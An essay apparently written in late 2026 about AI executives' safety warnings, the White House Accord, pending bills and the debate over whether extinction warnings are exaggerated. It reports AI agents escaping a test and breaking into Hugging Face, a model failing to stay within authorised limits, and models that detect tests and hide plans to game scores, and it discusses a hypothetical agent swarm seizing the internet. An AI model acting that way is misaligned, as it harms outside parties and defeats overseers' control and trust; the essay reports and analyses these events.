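In the third step, Amodei suggested a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement and likened it to the SALT treaties, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles. He thought such a deal was barely possible. Each superpower could count the other's missile silos by satellite, but satellites can't show whether a laboratory's AI is redesigning itself, so inspectors would have to be inside the laboratory.

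### A warning that falls due in 2027

Amodei's most specific warning was that a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the internet in 6 to 12 months, which means between 12 March and 12 September 2027. The swarm would use a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), and the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars, at least a hundred times the threshold in California's law. He was imagining agents more capable than OpenAI's but just as poorly aligned.

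Amodei called this his "worry" and gave no probability. Like his 2023 forecast about biology, it was about what AI would be able to do, so a year without an incident would not prove him wrong. A better test would measure how well the best agents of mid-2027 can spread across a large simulated network with active defenders. If they can't keep control of the network, he was probably wrong about the speed of progress.

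The warning is harder to judge because it is conditional. According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), the danger would arise unless companies spent more time on safeguards. If agents prove too weak to take over anything, Amodei could fairly credit a slowdown only if companies had trained or released models later than planned.

### What the other leaders agreed to

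Altman replied the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same kind of access. That weekend he added that AI development should be "slower than it otherwise could be" and that companies should start coordinating on safety without waiting for legislation. Seven weeks earlier, OpenAI had said that pacing would be needed at some point in the future.

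Musk wrote that Amodei was "right", according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*, but the statement did not commit his company xAI to anything. He and Mark Zuckerberg had lobbied Trump in May against an order on voluntary testing. In September Zuckerberg implied that the industry had no need to slow down together. He said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta's chief scientist had signed the July letter, so the company's leaders did not all agree.

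The executives agreed more on the word "pacing" than on what it required. Amodei wanted governments to make other companies accept evaluators. Altman's promise covered evaluators at his own company, while Zuckerberg preferred that each company judge its own models.

### Trump, the Security Council and Beijing

Trump rejected new controls. He said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and called people who raised safety concerns "Traitors", according to The Daily Beast's *Trump, 80, Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Crusade With Embarrassing Mistake*. After Hubinger's post, Bernie Sanders called on senators to meet about the danger, but Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little consensus among legislators. The window for passing anything before the November elections was "essentially shut", according to Everett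 and Gold's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026).

Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September, the Associated Press reported. Two days later, after China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Washington, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue between the two governments, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The governments reached this narrow agreement even though Beijing had criticised Amodei less than two weeks earlier for wanting to curb China's AI development.

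The channel with China is a small part of what Amodei meant by global coordination. It lets each government tell the other about an accident, but it does not limit what either country builds.

### What the companies signed

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang signed for their companies, Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, and Google's signature came from its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, instead of Demis Hassabis (Hindustan Times' *‘President of the Unites States’*). According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, each company agreed to four layers of control:

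- internal controls that monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways";
- an internal team to make sure those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator to check them as well;
- an independent committee of the board of directors to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

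The companies will also meet to set safety standards. The Accord adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Zuckerberg welcomed the Accord as a significant step. This is consistent with his earlier position, because the Accord leaves each company in charge of its own pace.

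The Accord ranks at or below voluntary testing on the scale of government responses. Under Trump's June order, a developer can at least choose to show the government its model, whereas under the Accord an auditor examines the company's controls and reports to its board. The Accord gives Trump no penalty to impose on a company that breaks its word. The Federal Trade Commission might be able to treat a broken promise as deception, but that power does not come from the Accord.

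Three of the four layers depend on people inside the company. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, an internal team would have needed more than permission to raise the alarm. The board committee is meant to address this, but it can only do so if its members are willing to overrule the chief executive.

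The table compares Amodei's plan with what existed at the start of December.

| Amodei's proposal | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access, which governments require | Voluntary external audits under the Accord; embedded evaluators at work at Anthropic and promised by OpenAI |
| Common standards and limits on the rate of progress among democracies | Meetings on standards, but no limits |
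| Verifiable agreements with China | An incident channel and a dialogue |

### Whether the warnings produced the Accord

The Accord came soon enough after Amodei's essay, 17 days, to have been a response to it, but the text gives little sign that officials were responding to the essay. It refers to safety and to building "trust with customers and the public", and none of its four layers deals with recursive self-improvement or the speed of development, the subjects that worried Amodei most.

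The promise that models will not hack other people's systems fits the summer's incidents much better. Basu described the Accord as Washington's answer to the worst run of AI safety failures so far. But Amodei was responding to the same failures, and gave the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for writing. If one event prompted both the warning and the Accord, the Accord would have followed the warning even if the warning had no effect.

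Of the Accord's provisions, external audits are the most likely to have come from Amodei, because he had proposed outside evaluators as his first step and Altman had immediately accepted the idea. But Illinois had passed a law in July that required audits, and Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had included them in their June draft bill. The Accord also omits the unusual parts of Amodei's version, permanent access for the evaluators and the right to publish their findings.

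Another explanation is political. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and reporters at the White House asked Trump whether his support for data centres, the large computing sites that AI needs, could hurt Republicans. A signing with six famous executives let him show that he was doing something about AI without regulating it. That would explain why there was a ceremony, but not why the terms were what they were.

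The best comparison is with 2023, when Biden announced voluntary commitments from seven companies 52 days after the extinction statement. Two presidents with very different views of regulation thus both obtained voluntary commitments soon after a burst of warnings, probably just because these are the quickest thing a White House can get. The July letter had more than a thousand signatures and made a modest request, yet the White House gathered the companies only two months later, after several more incidents. The September warnings may have hastened the Accord, but the public record isn't enough to separate their effect from that of the attacks.

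### Why the text was voluntary

The companies' reluctance is only part of the reason, because two of the leading developers were willing to accept more than the White House asked of them. OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules that same month, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had supported compulsory audits in Illinois.

People often blame competition with China for AI developers not slowing down. Scribner describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone benefits if all developers slow down, but one that slows down alone falls behind. Each developer does better by speeding up whatever the others do, so they all speed up and end up worse off than if they had all slowed down.

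Among American companies, this dilemma is an argument for a compulsory rule. A law that penalises companies for speeding up removes the advantage of doing so, which a voluntary agreement does not. The dilemma supports inaction only where no common authority exists, as between the United States and China. In that case, Amodei wants to widen the democracies' lead so that they can give up some of it for safety. Besides the chip restrictions he has long sought, he wants better protection against the theft and copying of models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He has said that a worldwide pause is "unlikely" (TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*).

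Fear of China can explain why the Accord sets no limit on pace. It explains much less well why the audits are voluntary, because an audit takes little time away from development. The fear also doesn't seem to have governed all of the administration's decisions. In June it took an American company's best models off the market for more than two weeks, and it had allowed Nvidia to sell advanced chips to China over Amodei's objections.

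Trump's dislike of regulation is a better explanation for the Accord's voluntary form than his wish to protect America's lead. The two motives are hard to separate completely, since he said he cancelled the May signing because he did not want to endanger that lead. But he could have made the audits compulsory without giving up much of it.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On the day of the Accord, Trump also signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official use (The White House's *Fact Sheet*, 2026). On 4 October he created the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Scott Bessent (Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups,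 religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Five days after its creation, the Force demanded that companies report incidents involving their agents, which went further than the Accord.

The Justice Department formed its own Super Intelligence Task Force under a memorandum of 13 October. The task force will coordinate AI investigations, set priorities for preventing misuse by foreign states and criminals, and serve as the department's main contact with Clayton's group, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. It also takes over the earlier task force's work of challenging state AI laws, and it will advise on legislation that avoids "burdensome regulation".

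### Bills before Congress

By November, Amodei was calling for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed that it include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. He said Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators and was voluntarily taking first steps towards the rest.

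He again argued for staying ahead because a leading company can pull others towards safer practices, but admitted that being ahead also accelerates the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replied that Anthropic's race towards superintelligence encourages others to race too, and that this is not worth it if Anthropic's own standards are inadequate. Much depends on those standards, and embedded evaluators who can publish their findings would help outsiders judge them.

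The elections made a federal law more likely. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the pollsters asked about the two together, and the more than 40 ballot measures that voters passed restricted data centres. Many voters may have been concerned about electricity bills and land rather than catastrophe.

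The AI Kill Switch Act, the bill closest to Amodei's concern about agents, would require large developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), a company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day, nearly seven times New York's maximum penalty for a repeat violation.

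The Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure and before the employees' letter, so the September warnings cannot have led to it. As written, it might not have covered the breach that prompted it, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems that a company offers to others. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, and the main model was unreleased.

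Lieu wanted Congress to pass the bill before the new members arrived. Obernolte hoped the House would approve his own AI bill by 3 January 2027, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. His bill would give the Commerce Department's AI testing centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Members of both parties were also trying to add stricter chip export controls to the annual defence bill, after criticism of how the administration had policed sales to China (Lau and colleagues).

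Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate, so a compulsory law would need either Trump's signature or the votes of up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

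## Are the warnings exaggerated? The evidence and the inference

Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public when their chief executives called for a slowdown in September 2026. When Anthropic filed the papers for its sale on 26 October, it told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Critics have said for years that such warnings are good for business, and they could now cite a share sale that analysts expected to value Anthropic at more than $1 trillion.

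### What the companies gain

The political scientist Ian Bremmer argued in GZERO Media in September that AI companies benefit from making their models sound all-powerful before a share sale. He thought they might also welcome a slower pace, because they were struggling to finance and build data centres. He believed that AI leaders exaggerate, "in some cases subconsciously and in others strategically", but that the underlying risks are real.

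*AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) and Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argue that warnings of extinction can also serve as advertising. Anthropic needs investors. It has lost money every year since its founding in 2021 and has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing power from Musk's AI company in a deal that runs into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

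Warnings may also help AI companies hire. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne, called the doomsday arguments "sci-fi" in an interview reported by the Los Angeles Times. He said the leading laboratories are tempted to use them because they help recruit "certain types of folks". He sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, so he knows the industry, but he gave no hiring data. The pitch would work only on people who already find the danger believable, which implies that at least some of the staff are sincere.

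The evidence gives less support to the idea that companies warn of catastrophe to get rules that hurt their rivals, because the state laws on catastrophic risk put the heaviest duties on large developers, including those that backed the laws.

Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues that the warnings would be terrible marketing, because they lead politicians to call for hearings and pauses just when the companies have to grow quickly to justify their valuations. It says the September warnings could hurt both companies' share sales. Anthropic still filed for its sale in October, with an expected value of more than $1 trillion. That weakens the argument that the warnings were a sacrifice, though it doesn't show that they raised the company's value.

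The warnings in Anthropic's filing are poor evidence that the dangers are either real or exaggerated. Companies must tell investors about risks when they sell shares, and a company that leaves one out may face lawsuits. Anthropic spent 93 of its 335 pages on risks, while SpaceX spent 38 of more than 250, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counted about 69,800 words in Anthropic's risk section and 15,600 in Meta's. But length is a bad measure of danger, since the risk section from Quantinuum, which builds quantum computers, had 50,400. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, said in CBS News's *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common in such filings.

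A company's motive to exaggerate is a good reason to give its warnings less weight. If Anthropic would warn of catastrophe whether or not the danger was real, its warning is evidence of neither danger nor safety. A listener who distrusts the company completely should judge the danger by the other evidence.

The two motives Bremmer attributes to AI companies would also lead them to say different things. A company that wants to excite investors has reason to promise rapid progress, while one that can't build data centres fast enough has reason to ask for delay. Both motives could be real, but the explanation is hard to test because it fits hype and caution equally well.

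### The missing steps

Bremmer also objects that nobody explains clearly how AI would kill everyone. When someone asked Coxon for details, he mentioned a new virus or a hacking spree against critical infrastructure. Bremmer called these "crisis risks", which could cause panic and deaths but would not end civilisation. He thinks they need regulation, and that people who worry about extinction would do more good by warning about these risks instead. Coxon admitted that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios".

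Gary Marcus, who testified beside Altman in 2023, makes a similar objection in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), though he sees good reason to believe that people at some of these companies really hold these fears. He argues that their expertise is technical and that they know little about how wars work or how societies respond to threats. Even if a superintelligent machine wanted power, he writes, someone would still have to explain how it would get from wanting power to killing every human, and he has never seen anyone do this well.

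Marcus also claims that a decade of such talk has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, with investors adding billions each time. This could be true even if every warning was sincere. But *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT both attracted the investment and made people more afraid. Investors can see what the products do. To show that the warnings brought in money, Marcus would need evidence that investors responded to them rather than to the products released around the same time.

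The usual reply to the complaint that the warnings are vague is that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without predicting the moves. That is a fair answer to someone who demands an exact account of how a catastrophe would happen. But it assumes that AI will be far more capable than people and will work against them, which are the points in dispute.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the scientific evidence by a large group of experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio, contains evidence for both sides of this debate. It reports that capabilities that could undermine human control have improved in tests since January 2025. Some models can tell a test from real use. Some find ways to score well without doing the task properly, and learn to hide their plans to do so.

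The same experts also found a lack of detailed threat modelling, the step-by-step analysis that Bremmer and Marcus say is missing. They could not say how capable or how prone to harmful behaviour a model would have to be before governments should require safety measures. Even with an agreed threshold, capabilities may combine in ways that make it hard to tell when a model has crossed it. They concluded that there is not yet enough evidence to determine reliably whether and how today's capabilities would lead to a loss of control.

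Given these gaps, two experts can accept every test result in the review and still reach different conclusions if one expects deceptive behaviour to grow with capability and the other expects developers to train it out. The review appeared in February 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in showed that agents can act against outsiders without permission, but it is much weaker evidence about whether future systems could escape control permanently.

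### Real dangers and extraordinary remedies

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who describe AI as a "normal technology", agree that people can misuse it for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, disputes what follows from that. They consider a government measure more extraordinary the more of these features it has:

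- It restricts something because of harm that people expect, not harm that has happened.
- It puts the burden on people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a developer instead of the criminal who misuses its model.
- It avoids the normal process of making law, for instance through an emergency declaration.

They argue that the more of these apply, the better the justification has to be. All three applied to the Commerce Department's order against Claude Fable 5, issued a month later.

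They also reject the nuclear comparison as a guide to policy. States can control nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to get, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known, and rivals can match the best models within months. If restrictions gain only a few months, governments should spend that time preparing hospitals, schools and power companies for attacks. For biology, they want better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

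Narayanan and Kapoor's best historical example is fuzzing, in which a program bombards software with random inputs to find flaws. Fuzzers have been better than people at this for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders adopted them, and software became safer. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that earlier transitions were painful, and that teenagers could knock major websites offline. They also accept that AI could again give attackers a temporary advantage.

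Their argument works better for misuse than for agents that act without permission. In July there was no criminal to blame for the break-in at Hugging Face, and OpenAI had set up the test that went wrong. A rule about how OpenAI contains its agents would lack the first feature, because the harm has already happened, and the second, because the burden would fall on the party responsible. Their essay is therefore a good argument against withdrawing a model over a minor bypass, but a much weaker one against requiring companies to contain their agents.

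### Concern outside the companies

Many people with nothing to sell reject the warnings, but many others take them seriously, which suggests that the warnings are not only marketing. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the danger. According to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he told the BBC in September that Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% was "not unreasonable".

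Staff have also criticised their own employers. The Standard's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risks* describes videos in which current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said that their fears were sincere and not marketing. Palisade Research, which collected the videos, campaigns on AI safety and is unlikely to have sought out employees who were not worried. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, said there was a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon and that the industry was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. His criticism included OpenAI, whose non-profit board he joined that week (Ghaffary, *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*).

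It is tempting to line up the percentages these people give, but they are not answers to the same question.

| Who | Stated chance | Of what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Up to 20% | AI destroying humanity | No date |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | No date |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | AI killing all humans | Within ten years |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Human extinction | No date |
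| Machine-learning researchers in one survey (median) | 5% | Outcomes such as extinction, if AI reaches human level | No date |

Amodei's figure could include disasters that most people survive. The researchers' figure is conditional on AI reaching human level, so their overall estimate would be lower if they doubted it would.

Big Technology calls the percentages guesswork that only looks like mathematics. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* compares the debate to a late-night argument in a student dormitory. The critics are right that nobody has calculated these numbers from data. But "very unlikely" is also a guess, and a number at least lets people see how much they disagree.

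Prospect also questions why journalists treat people who build AI as experts on whether it will end the world. Knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone an expert on epidemics or power grids. This is a good reason to consult specialists in those fields too, but the specialists would still need AI researchers to tell them what the models can do.

The forecasting record gives the warnings some indirect support. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with a good record of prediction, said in 2026 that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. This weakens the argument, made by many sceptics, that dangerous capabilities are far away. However, a forecaster can be wrong about how fast models improve and still be right that societies will cope. In the institute's survey that spring, the median expert expected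 AI to become better than nearly all professionals at non-physical work in 2050, assuming this happens this century.

### Pauses, and a pledge that Anthropic dropped

Companies that believe their own warnings should sometimes give something up because of them. OpenAI did so at least twice after the break-in at Hugging Face. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of the training that prepares its latest models for release. In September, after more trouble with its agents, it paused training of its most advanced models. Spokesperson Liz Bourgeois cited the September pause when a reporter asked what the companies stood to gain from their warnings, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

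OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Reuters. Delaying a flagship product shortly before a share sale is expensive, and OpenAI's competitors were releasing new models at the time.

These decisions are good evidence that OpenAI was worried about losing control of its agents, but weaker evidence that it feared extinction. Its agents had broken into another company, and federal investigators were asking questions. Even a company that didn't fear extinction would want to prevent a second break-in. A model that exceeds its authority is also a defective product for ordinary customers. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, was unimpressed by the industry's idea of pacing, which he summarised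 as "don't speed up a lot".

Anthropic's record is more awkward because in February 2026 it weakened a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for developing dangerous models. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Because OpenAI is so close behind, that exception could cover most situations in which a pause would matter.

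A cynic would say that Anthropic kept its promise only until keeping it hurt its business. Anthropic's best defence is the argument Amodei gave for his September proposals, that if a careful company stops alone, a less careful one will take the lead. That argument is consistent with real fear, and it supports his call for the whole industry to slow down together. Anthropic also paused some development for safety reasons that summer, when the old pledge no longer applied.

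But the same defence would let a company continue however dangerous it thought its work was, as long as a rival was close. The old pledge was useful to outsiders because it committed Anthropic to accept a loss if a stated condition was met, so they could have caught the company breaking it. Under the new policy, they have to judge how large Anthropic's lead is, which is much easier to dispute. The change makes it harder to check Anthropic's warnings against its conduct, but it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, because a company's sincerity doesn't determine whether its warnings are correct.

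### What three quiet years would show

People often argue that the warnings must be exaggerated because nothing terrible has happened yet. A simple calculation shows how little this can prove.

Suppose someone warns of a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, with the same risk each year. The yearly risk *r* satisfies (1 − *r*)¹⁰ = 0.9, so *r* is about 1.05%. The chance of getting through three years safely is then 0.9 to the power 0.3, or about 97%, so we should expect three years without catastrophe even if the warning is exactly right.

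A sceptic who puts the ten-year chance of catastrophe at 0.1% would give three quiet years a probability of about 99.97%. The person giving the warning would put it at about 96.9%. The ratio of the warner's figure to the sceptic's is 0.969, so three quiet years reduce the odds in favour of the warning by about 3%. An observer who began by thinking both people equally likely to be right should now give the warner a 49.2% chance instead of 50%.

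At this rate it would take about 66 quiet years to halve the odds. Many people who worry about AI also think most of the risk lies in later years, when models will be more capable, which would make the early quiet years even weaker evidence. For extinction in particular, people can only ever record years in which it didn't happen, because nobody would be left to record it if it did.

The calculation shows that three years without a disaster don't refute a 10% forecast. They don't support it either, because the sceptic also expected three quiet years, and slightly more confidently. Bolder forecasts are easier to test. If someone had forecast a 90% chance of disaster within ten years, the chance of three quiet years would be only about 50%, and those years would roughly halve the odds that this forecast was right rather than the sceptic's.

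### Claims that people can check

Observers can test claims about what a model can do much faster than they can test warnings of extinction. Suppose a company says its model takes over a certain test network in 80% of attempts, and a sceptic says 10%. If independent testers try three times and the model fails each time, the odds that the company is right fall by a factor of about 91. It would take more than 400 years without extinction to lower the odds on the extinction warning by as much.

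Some of the companies' claims can be tested. The trials of AI help in biology tested one of them, and the result for novices in the laboratory was mixed. Epoch AI largely confirmed that Mythos Preview was unusually good at writing exploits. Two of Anthropic's forecasts have deadlines in 2027. Anthropic forecast that many other companies will have models like Mythos Preview by June, and Amodei warned that by September a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the internet. Some experts consider such a takeover far-fetched because the internet is so fragmented, according to the Associated Press.

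Critics can also judge Amodei's record by his warning about office jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor think rapid, widespread job losses are unlikely because businesses take time to change how they work. In May they noted that American unemployment was still below 5% and that employment was rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. If they continue to be right, people should also have less trust in Amodei's predictions about when other changes will happen.

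These tests can show whether a particular step towards human extinction is possible, and whether the person giving the warning tends to be early, late or right, but they can't show directly whether AI will cause extinction. A company that wants people to believe its larger warnings should therefore publish more of the smaller ones, with dates and the results that would prove them wrong.

### What the warnings do to public opinion

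Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk distracts from existing dangers, such as the military use of AI to kill people. If she is right, even true warnings could do harm.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, that tested part of this idea. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans, the second, in May, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, 4,800 Americans. Participants were randomly assigned to read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to a control group that read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in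 style would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter. Those who had read about existential risk rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. But every group in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, than a catastrophe, and more likely to cause them.

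Hoes and Gilardi's statement that they found no consistent evidence of distraction is more careful than their paper's title and describes the results better. In the first experiment, reading about extinction slightly increased people's belief that AI could cause immediate harms. In the second, it lowered people's rating of how much those harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, as the distraction theory predicts, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The third experiment, which was larger, found no such drop.

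Five headlines are also far fewer than people see over years of news coverage, and the experiments did not test whether any effect would last. They took place in 2024, before AI agents had broken into any computer systems.

A longer discussion can change people's estimates more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of attendees before and after a March 2026 discussion at Harvard of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The share who thought reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

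These people had chosen to attend, and most were already worried, so the figures don't represent the public. There was also no comparison group. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of the self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The experts may have heard the arguments before, or newcomers may be easier to frighten. Either way, public alarm after a burst of warnings is poor evidence that the warnings are sound.

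But Shoker's complaint is mostly about institutions, so experiments on individuals can't answer it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Hoes and Gilardi's result doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A voter can worry about two things at once more easily than a small agency can investigate both. To find out whether one concern crowds out another, researchers would have to track budgets, staff and investigations over several years.
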